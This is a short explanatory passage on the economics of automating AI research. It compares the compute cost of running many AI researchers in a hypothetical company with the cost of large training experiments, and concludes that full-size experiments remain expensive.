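A company might also want a lot of automated research labour because it uses little compute compared with large experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company, AutomatedCorp, that can run an AI researcher as good as the best human, at human speed, on a fifth of an H100, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Two million of its ten million chips would be enough to run 200,000 such researchers at 50 times human speed. If the largest training run takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a single near-frontier experiment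 at 1% of that size uses as much compute as running one of these researchers at human speed for 3,000 years.

AI systems may never think that cheaply, but if they do, a company can afford a huge amount of thought about which experiments to run. It still has to pay for the full-size experiment when neither theory nor smaller runs can predict whether a method will work at that size.
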